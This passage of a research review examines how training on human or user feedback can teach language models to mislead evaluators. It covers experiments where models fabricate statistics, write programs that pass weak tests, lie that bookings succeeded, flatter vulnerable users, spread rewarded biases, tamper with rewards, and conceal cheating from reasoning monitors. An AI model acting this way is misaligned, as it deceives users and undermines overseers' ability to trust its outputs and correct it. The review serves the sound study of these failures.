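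People then judged answers that each model had written before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage but had only three minutes per question. The 10 evaluators for the programming task were the students mentioned earlier, who had ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial, particularly those who simply agreed with the model.

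| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved.

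The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question in the reading task had only two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer, and only their arguments differed. The comparison in that task therefore comes close to the causal test for inducible errors.

The evaluators were weak judges of the reading task even before training. About half the answers were correct, and when exactly half are, Youden's J equals 1 minus twice the error rate. By this estimate, J fell from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward model and from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general one. The negative value means that evaluators approved wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

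These figures come from 250 questions per task, of which both versions got roughly 100 wrong. The starting false positive rates in the two reading settings differ by 5.7 points although both runs began from the same model, which suggests how much the results depend on the sample. But the error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain statistically, with a p-value of 0.049.

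Evaluators don't seem to have become careless. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning alone, taught the models to convince people. The control is less informative for the reading task, because the true reward did not depend on the arguments, and these were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "not sure".

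### How wrong answers became more convincing

The researchers used evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to work out what had misled them. In the reading task, both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence, but evaluators often found the starting model's inventions nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also quoted real passages selectively. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their fallacies were harder to spot.

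In programming, wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. One such program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the complete test set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could see where the mistake was because the program was neatly divided into parts. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

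A policy can mislead its evaluators without intending to deceive them. The two easiest tests resemble the tests that students write in ten minutes, so a program that training has shaped to pass the easiest tests will often pass the students' tests too.

### What the reading models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work, but in December 2025 they instead published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that much of the effect may come from flaws in the training set-up that they found in the published code.

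The first flaw is that both reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether a quotation was real. The task-specific reward model did not receive the passages during its training on human verdicts either.

The second flaw is that the policy saw only the first 482 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question. It judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. (With the full passage, GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly, so its judgment is probably reasonable.)

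So the policy could rarely find the correct option, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The main way left to earn a higher reward was to argue more persuasively. When the critics repeated the original training with the general reward model, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found milder issues in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit and lost their endings. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect in programming.

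### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and three changes:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full passage.
- Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama 2 7B.
- The policy reasoned before choosing an option, and the reward model received more detailed instructions.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. With the shortened passages restored and the other two changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original.

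This is strong evidence that the missing text mattered, but the rerun has limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. It covered one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators. Because each run needed eight high-end graphics chips for about three days, the effects of changing the model and changing the instructions were not tested separately. The new instructions also told the policy that a fact checker would mark which quotations appeared in the passage, and told the reward model not to trust any that did not. This discourages one of the main tactics that had misled people.

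The critics' rerun also looked for a different effect from the one originally claimed: a training reward that rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues mainly found that human approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still become more convincing, and only human judgments would reveal it.

Even in the full rerun, the remaining wrong answers might have become more persuasive, but that would matter less because there were fewer of them. Wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per 100 answers, so even if the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, evaluators would have approved about 20 wrong answers per 100 after training, compared with about 24 before.

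### The authors' reply

In a reply included in the critique, the original authors maintain that the deception was unintended. They say they deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate flawed supervision, but never told the models to deceive people, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. The models learned to satisfy a reward model or a simple program, and then misled people. The authors argue that these training signals differ enough from human evaluators to call the result unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

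They also defend the set-up as realistic. Popular training software often shortens long texts, and developers with less computing power than the largest companies may have to do the same. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with limited time can't check a long text against every answer.

The second argument is only partly convincing. The human evaluators in the experiment could read the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The critics add that judges in the earlier work that inspired this design could rely on a tool that verified quotations or on a debate between two models.

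The two sides also disagree about whether the paper disclosed these choices. Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions them. A table in its appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

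### What the dispute leaves standing

The critics did not dispute the human measurements, which showed that people approved more wrong answers after the models were trained. The disagreement is about how far this result extends beyond these set-ups.

The reading experiment now looks like an extreme case of a common situation. Developers sometimes train models on questions that the model can't answer and the evaluator can't check, so a convincing argument earns more reward than an attempt to be right. The experiment suggests that training under those conditions teaches a policy to persuade the reward model, and that this persuasion can carry over to people. The rerun suggests that training mostly improves accuracy when the policy can find the correct answer and the reward model can check it. Neither experiment measured how often real training resembles each case, which remains unknown.

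The control run slightly complicates the critics' explanation. The policy's accuracy on the reading task improved when training rewarded correct answers directly, probably because it could still learn, for example, which kinds of option tend to be correct. If that run also used the shortened passages, the missing text was only part of the problem, and another important part was the reward model's inability to recognise a correct answer.

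The programming result holds up better but is weaker evidence about human feedback. Its reward came from two easy tests that imitated what the students did, so the training used no human judgments. The result is also based on only ten evaluators.

### Later work on training and persuasion

Two papers from October 2026 study persuasion training more directly. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured how much 835 Americans changed their minds on ten divisive issues, such as whether to abolish the penny, after reading texts from differently trained models.

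They began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which other developers had removed most of the tendency to refuse requests. They trained it on conspiracy websites to remove the rest, and then on persuasive arguments, which made its texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). Finally, they trained the model to prefer arguments that had changed people's minds over arguments that had not. This step, the most similar to training on human feedback, added almost no persuasiveness (d = 0.03).

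This result is a reason not to assume that every round of preference training makes a model more persuasive, but the evidence is weak. With about 167 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. The last training stage used a fixed set of existing arguments, whereas reinforcement learning lets a policy try new ones and learn which succeed. The study also measured whether people changed their opinions, not whether they approved wrong answers.

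The 2026 paper *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* used reinforcement learning with simulated listeners and rewarded models only for shifting a listener's beliefs. In one set of legal cases with stubborn listeners, the policy invented about one claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. It made false claims less consistently with neutral listeners. Models also fabricated evidence in the disputed reading experiment, but this experiment rewarded persuasion explicitly, while ordinary training on feedback rewards it only by accident.

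### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

The critics of the reading experiment accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened with feedback from users. One of them, Micah Carroll, had earlier co-led an experiment on user feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, played by other language models. They repeatedly collected conversations, selected those with the best and worst ratings, and trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst.

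They tested four kinds of conversation, and the policy learned to do harm in all of them within a few rounds:

- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users to do harmful things that they already wanted to do, such as taking drugs.
- When users were unsure about a risky choice, it left out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead.
- In political discussions, it agreed strongly with the user's views, however extreme.
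- When a booking system failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded.

The last case resembles the installation example from the previous section, because the user could not see the error message.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the policy could read notes about each user's character. It learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and sensible advice to the other 98%.

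A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 30% of the time. Other users approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 70% of the time. If the policy can't tell users apart, honest advice gets 69.2% approval overall and harmful encouragement gets 11.6%. If it can, the most rewarding policy gives harmful encouragement to susceptible users and honest advice to everyone else. Its overall approval rate is 70.4%, so a developer looking at the average would hardly notice the difference.

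Standard tests often missed the change as well. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language barely moved in many cases, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they were the same as before training.

The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them. For example, it told someone considering a film festival pass that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring.

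Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to approve of harmful answers, much as Egashira and colleagues built flaws into their checkers. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit such users, but not how many real users are like them. Williams and colleagues used simulated users because repeated training with real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers.

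### Users and paid raters

Feedback from users and paid raters may therefore lead to different errors. A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among raters. But users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, and some chatbots also store notes about past conversations.

Users also judge answers about their own lives and opinions, where Shapira and colleagues expected the bias towards agreement to be strongest. Some evidence is consistent with this expectation. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred answers that validated them, although these answers changed how they saw their own responsibility in a situation and whether they intended to repair it. A paid rater reading the same exchange has less reason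 to want the user to be right.

Paid raters also work from written instructions, and developers can screen them and check their work, whereas users choose when to click and what standard to apply.

Williams and colleagues conclude that paid raters should be strictly harder to exploit than users, so the disputed experiment with paid evaluators would give a cautious estimate of what training on user feedback could do. This is plausible for flattery and emotional pressure, but less clear for facts. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code on a real project may discover a mistake that a paid rater with ten minutes would miss. But this depends on when users give feedback. A user who clicks thumbs up as soon as the chatbot claims to have booked a table can't yet know that the booking doesn't exist.

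### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a real product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

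The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

The worked example of persuasive wrong answers suggests how a small change in rewards could do this. Training amplifies whichever trait earns more reward in total, so a new reward only has to be large enough for agreeable answers to earn more than more candid ones.

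The published evidence does not show how much of the change the clicks caused. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data. The company reported that each part of the update had looked beneficial on its own. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. To isolate the effect of the clicks, OpenAI would have to publish a comparison with a model trained identically except for the click-based reward.

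The episode also does not show that the model became better at passing off false answers as true, because telling someone that their anger is justified may not involve any false claim. Users' approval of such answers was still an evaluator error by the definition used here, because OpenAI did not want them, as its published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of evaluator as the new reward. A small group of users tried the update, and their clicks, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' reactions were positive.

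## Can a policy change the evaluator or the training data, and not only a single verdict?

Most of the errors described so far involve a response that misleads the evaluator about itself. A policy's responses can also change how evaluators judge *other* responses. For example, long answers can tire a rater, who then misjudges a short one. Working conditions can have a similar effect, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained raters, but the policy may have played no part in those errors.

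Training doesn't always reinforce a policy's effect on its evaluators. With GRPO, each response gets credit only for its own verdict. If one response makes a rater more lenient towards the next hundred, those hundred get the credit. But if the reward covers a whole conversation, the policy's early messages share the credit for the user's later approval.

### Standards that move with the policy

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's judgment of an action depends on the learner's earlier behavior. They asked crowdworkers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing green squares. After each step, the crowdworkers moved a slider that ran from punishments, such as a mild electric shock, to rewards, such as treats, and the researchers converted its position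 to a number between −50 and 50.

The crowdworkers were told that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest allowed route. The dog was really a fixed program that behaved in one of these three ways for two rounds and always took the detour in the third. The table shows the feedback on the first step of the third round, which was the same step every time.

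| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish the step otherwise. The difference between the alright and good dogs was not statistically reliable.

MacGlashan and colleagues regard this as sensible teaching. Such feedback resembles an action's *advantage*, which is its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. A learner that nearly always takes the first gets about +1 for trying the second. The same action earns about −1 if the learner nearly always takes the third. Praise for the third action fades to zero as the learner settles on it, which saves the teacher effort. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm that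 interprets feedback this way and used it to teach a robot five behaviours.

A moving standard therefore doesn't have to cause errors, but it can when the training algorithm treats feedback about improvement as a fixed score for the action. The learner may then unlearn a good action as the praise for it fades, which MacGlashan and colleagues report for an earlier algorithm. It could also learn to misbehave repeatedly so that it can collect praise for improving. They cite research in which learners that treated feedback as a reward to maximize often fell into cycles of repeated praise that their trainers had not intended.

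A moving standard may do less harm with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score anyway. Suppose a rater can tell correct answers from wrong ones but always approves the better half of what she sees. If the policy is correct 20% of the time, she approves every correct answer and 37.5% of the wrong ones. If it is correct 80% of the time, she approves no wrong answers but rejects 37.5% of the correct ones. Youden's J is 0.625 in both cases, so training still pushes in the right direction. But her approval rate is always 50%, so it can't show whether the policy is improving.

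### A bias that comes with good answers

The policy also writes the responses that evaluators compare. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how this can teach a reward model a bias that the evaluators don't have:

1. The policy's better responses tend to contain the bias, and its worse ones don't.
2. Evaluators compare the responses and correctly prefer the better ones.
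3. The comparisons record which response won but not why.
4. A reward model that fits the comparisons gives credit for the bias as well as the quality, and training makes the bias more common.

Even if no evaluator makes a mistake, the mix of responses a policy supplies can cause an error that first appears in the reward model.

In the main experiment, the bias was a habit of mentioning "AI". Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its responses were helpful, safe and full of the word "AI". The others were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred response contained the bias, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Twenty crowdworkers judged responses to about 1,000 prompts,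 with similar results (36.1% and 1.3%).

When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" in 79.4% of cases. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the response with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs.

When the researchers trained the policy with this reward model, the share of its responses that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's responses to the original ones more and more often, because they had become more helpful. A developer who measured only overall preference would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

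The researchers repeated best-of-N selection with nine other biases, including sexist propaganda, promotion of Tesla and statements in favour of the AI's own continued operation, and all nine became more common. They also varied how closely the "AI" habit was tied to quality.

| Link between the bias and quality | Biased responses, N = 1 | Biased responses, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, mainly on prompts with "can you" | 20% | 60% |
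| Strong, on all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Weak | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Negligible | | no increase |

Two mechanisms contribute here, and Hahm and colleagues tested each separately. The first is selection. Four public reward models scored responses lower for mentioning "AI", other things being equal, but best-of-N selection with these models still made the word more common, because this policy's better responses tended to contain it. This follows the earlier rule that a trait spreads if it tends to accompany high rewards, and it requires no error in the evaluator or the reward model.

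The second mechanism is the reward model's acquired error. To isolate it, the researchers used the tampered comparisons to train reward models for two other policies, in which the bias had no link to quality. The share of biased responses rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. So the error can spread to a new policy, but these increases are much smaller than the rise to 100%, which probably depended on the original policy's habits. In a test with best-of-N selection, the bias spread about as much when only 5% of the comparisons favoured it and the rest were ordinary data.

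Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality on purpose, and they say it is an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. A strong link seems unlikely to arise by chance, but the result for the weak link suggests that a small difference in quality may be enough.

*Reward tampering* is an older term for a policy interfering directly with the system that calculates its reward, for example by editing the tests that grade its code. One such edit can corrupt every later verdict. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues that trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In some cases the models then tampered with their reward without any training on tampering. Hahm and colleagues point out that the files these models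 edited did not affect their training, so the experiment shows that models can attempt tampering but not what happens when it succeeds.

### Which version of a person sets the true reward?

Repeated contact with a policy can also change what a person believes or wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function for each *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

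In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first Bob dislikes them and would rate an exposure −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates each further exposure +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Under this scoring, the best policy for an interaction of three or more steps is to turn Bob into a believer.

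A more general proof covers simple cases with two cognitive states, where an AI action can permanently move the person into the second state. If the person's long-run average rating after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a policy that plans far enough ahead will always change the person.

It is hard to say whether Bob's later approval is an evaluator error. He sincerely approves, so the evaluator reward matches what he now wants. But the original Bob would not want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe in them. To define the true reward, the designers have to specify whether the original Bob's preferences count or the later Bob's. They can't decide this from the numbers alone, because the same numbers could describe a pupil who dislikes mathematics until a tutor persists with it. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story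 about identical numbers can make the influence look desirable.

They compare eight possible answers and find a problem with each.

| Whose rating counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more |
| The person at the start | Can entrench early views, and may still reward influence |
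| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop further, and may still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, if the AI plans only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| One version that the designers choose as correct | Requires a contested moral choice, and may still reward influence |
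| Every version, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as its doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

The third answer does not stop an AI from changing a person's preferences, even though an AI serving the person's original wishes may seem to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition motivates him to become one, and he then finds that he hates it and is miserable.

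Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. In Bob's case, the gain comes only after the second step, so a policy that plans one step ahead would leave him alone. But the same policy would show people clickbait, because the loss of their trust comes later.

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles the second answer in the table, because raters compare responses after reading them, when the responses may already have influenced their judgment. They suggest that RLHF may therefore reward flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information.

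These invented examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the designers know how the AI's actions change people. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumption strengthens their argument, since the moral problem remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without solving that problem.

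The problem matters less for questions with a checkable answer, because changing Bob's beliefs doesn't change the correct answer. It may also matter less when contact is brief. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, the effect of a single conversation had mostly faded months later, though the effect of daily conversations might last longer.

A rater may not always have an original preference to protect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often construct their preferences on the spot from cues in the context, or answer without holding any opinion. Removing the most inconsistent raters from their data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater has no settled view, cues in the response may decide her verdict.

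### Evaluator and policy adapting to each other

Developers also update evaluators by retraining reward models, strengthening judges and adding examples of known tricks, and then train the policy again. Wang, Tian and colleagues call this cycle *evaluator–policy co-adaptation* and treat it as one of three causes of reward hacking. The other two are that evaluators give the same score to very different behaviours, and that training pushes the policy towards whichever of these is easiest to produce.

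Baker and colleagues studied models that cheated at programming tasks. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers included the monitor in the training signal, models could learn to keep cheating without revealing their intentions in the written reasoning. Although the evaluator had improved, its remaining errors became harder to find.

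The feedback loop is more direct when the same model writes the responses and judges them. According to the survey, one system of this kind often failed to develop a reliable judge from its own ratings alone and needed human preference data. Without outside information, the model can make the same mistakes in judging as in writing.

The survey claims more broadly that evaluators and policies often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. This is a hypothesis, and one of the two studies cited in support found mostly improvement.

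### Does retraining correct the errors or absorb them?

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small policy for four rounds. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy again. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked far better than the alternatives. The reward models became harder to exploit, but the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version.

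However, a large, fixed reward model stood in for the human raters, and its verdicts were correct by definition. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can correct a reward model that mispredicts its evaluators' verdicts, but not what happens when the policy misleads the evaluators.

In that case, retraining the reward model can make matters worse. The evaluator in the earlier worked example approves 70% of correct answers and 90% of persuasive wrong ones. Suppose the first reward model has seen few persuasive wrong answers and scores them 0.5, below the 0.7 it gives correct answers, so training favours correct answers. The next reward model, trained on fresh verdicts, learns that the evaluator approves 90% of persuasive wrong answers, and training starts to favour them. It predicts the evaluator's verdicts more accurately than the first model did, but it is worse at identifying correct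 answers.

Hahm and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model. In each new round, they had GPT-4.1 rank responses from the best policy so far, added the rankings to the earlier comparisons, trained a new reward model, and started again from the original policy.

| Round | Only the preferred response is biased | Only the rejected response is biased | Both are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 0.12% | 3.12% |
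| 3 | 22.48% | 0.06% | 49.69% |
| 5 | 16.88% | 0.04% | 64.52% |

In the second and third rounds, the bias spread as it had in the first. By the fifth round it spread much less, but the quality of the responses also improved more slowly. The best policies mentioned "AI" in almost every response, so in most new pairs both responses had the bias, and the reward model could not learn anything about the bias from them.

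Among the pairs that differed in bias, the biased response won 99.7% of the time in round 1 and 99.8% in round 5. Retraining had made the misleading comparisons a smaller share of the data without adding any that favored the unbiased response. GPT-4.1 tended to choose the response without the word "AI" when all else was equal, but the policy rarely produced a good response without the word. Correcting the bias would probably have required good, unbiased responses from another source.

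Retraining may also fail if the policy has changed the evaluator. Carroll and colleagues note that if developers asked Bob for fresh feedback after he had become a believer, he might ask for more conspiracy theories. A reward model trained on that feedback would accurately reflect his new preference. Feedback from people who had never used the system could reveal the change, but the developers would still have to decide whether those people's views should override Bob's.

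## Is it an error when a clear, persuasive explanation wins approval for a correct answer?

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 46, and a policy gives that answer in two responses. One lists the steps tersely, and a rater loses track of them and rejects it. The other explains the same steps in a warm, assured tone, and she approves it. She is right to approve it because 46 is correct, but if she did so because the explanation was pleasant to read, she might also have approved a wrong answer such as 48.

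### Three views of the same approval

On the *verdict view*, there is no error, because R-human and R* agree. The persuasive explanation even prevented one, since rejecting 46 would have been a false negative.

On the *luck view*, the verdict is right by accident if the same presentation would have won approval for a wrong answer. Bertrand Russell gave a similar example, in which someone looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Their belief is true, but if they had looked an hour later, they would have formed the same belief and it would have been false.

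The *style view* is about whether a way of writing that the policy uses across many answers helps evaluators tell correct answers from wrong ones. It does not assess any single verdict.

An invented example shows how the views differ. Raters approve 70% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones when the policy writes plainly. Two persuasive styles each raise approval of correct answers to 90%. The *smooth* style skips the difficult steps, while the *open* style sets out every step so a reader can check it. The fourth column gives Youden's J, the approval rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, and the last column assumes half of the answers are correct.

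| Style | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | J | Share of approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 25% | 0.45 | 74% |
| Smooth | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 60% |
| Open | 90% | 15% | 0.75 | 86% |

The smooth and open styles look identical on correct answers, so they count the same under the verdict view. Under the style view, the open style is better than plain writing and the smooth style is worse. The difference matters most when the policy is often wrong. If the policy answered correctly 90% of the time, 96% of approved answers would be correct in the plain style, 93% in the smooth style and 98% in the open style.

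We can also apply the luck view to these numbers if we assume that anyone who approves a wrong answer in some style would also approve a correct one in that style. Of every 90 correct answers that raters approve in the smooth style, they would have approved 60 even if the answers had been wrong. So two-thirds of these approvals are lucky, compared with one-sixth for the open style. The share is 36% for the plain style, so plain writing doesn't remove luck either.

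### How correct rewards can teach a harmful style

Suppose developers train a policy only on problems it always solves, and half of its responses are plain and half persuasive. Raters approve 70% of the plain responses and 90% of the persuasive ones, for an average of 80%. GRPO therefore pushes the policy, on average, towards persuasive responses and away from plain ones. The persuasive style spreads even though every answer is correct and so the training data contain no false positives.

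The smooth and open styles both earn 90% approval on these problems, so the rewards don't favor either. The policy may still settle on the smooth style if it is easier to write or if the policy already used it more often. Because habits carry over between problems, the policy will probably write its wrong answers smoothly too on harder problems later, and raters will approve 60% of them instead of 25%.

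If the training data include problems that the policy often gets wrong, the rewards favour the smooth style. When half of the answers are correct, raters approve 75% of smooth answers, 52.5% of open ones and 47.5% of plain ones. The smooth style's advantage over the open style comes entirely from wrong answers.

This is milder than the earlier example, in which raters approved persuasive wrong answers more often than correct ones. Here, raters approve correct smooth answers more often than wrong ones, so training still improves accuracy, but the signal is weaker. With the ideal formula and a β of 5, a policy that starts correct half the time ends up correct 90% of the time if it always writes plainly, 82% if it always writes smoothly, and 98% if it always writes openly.

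A developer could reward approval only when a trusted checker confirms that the answer is correct. Wrong answers would then earn nothing, whatever their style. But correct answers would still earn the same in the smooth and open styles, so training would not teach the policy to write in a way that reveals its mistakes.

### If clarity is part of the goal

Designers may want clear explanations for their own sake, for instance in a chatbot that tutors pupils. The true reward could then be 1 for a correct answer that is easy to follow and 0.8 for one that is hard to follow, so the 20-point rise in approval would not be an error.

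Wrong answers are harder to score. If clarity adds 0.2 to the reward of any answer, a clear wrong answer deserves more than an unclear one. But raters approve wrong answers less often in the open style than in the plain style, because they can see the mistake. By this standard, they would be underrating the open-style answers, even though clarity had helped them see the mistake. The designers could avoid this by counting clarity only when the answer is correct, or by defining it in terms of what it lets a reader notice.

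Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) take the second approach in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call an output legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any errors. The open style comes close to this standard, but the smooth style fails it, however pleasant it is to read.

Developers would have to ask people how clear an answer is, and people may judge this by how easily the text reads. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants whether explanations had helped them understand how a model reached its answer. Participants rated 83% of the explanations that argued only for the answer as helpful, compared with 72% of those that argued both sides. Yet participants who saw both sides were slightly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.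 A reward for perceived clarity could therefore favour the less informative explanation.

### Persuasion with and without an opponent

More persuasive arguments can help or harm evaluators, depending on whether anyone argues back. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using two-option questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The judges could not read the story, but the models advising them could.

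In a *debate*, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The models could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
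| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They then made the models more persuasive, mainly through best-of-N selection with another model scoring the arguments. They measured persuasiveness by how often a judge sided with the model, which required no answer key. In debates, more persuasive models made the language-model judges more accurate, because the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew with skill. In consultancies, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, because the optimization helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the correct one.

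Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In a debate, the opponent can also point out a weak step or quote a passage that contradicts it. In the invented example's terms, the same optimization moved judges towards the open style's results with an opponent and towards the smooth style's results without one.

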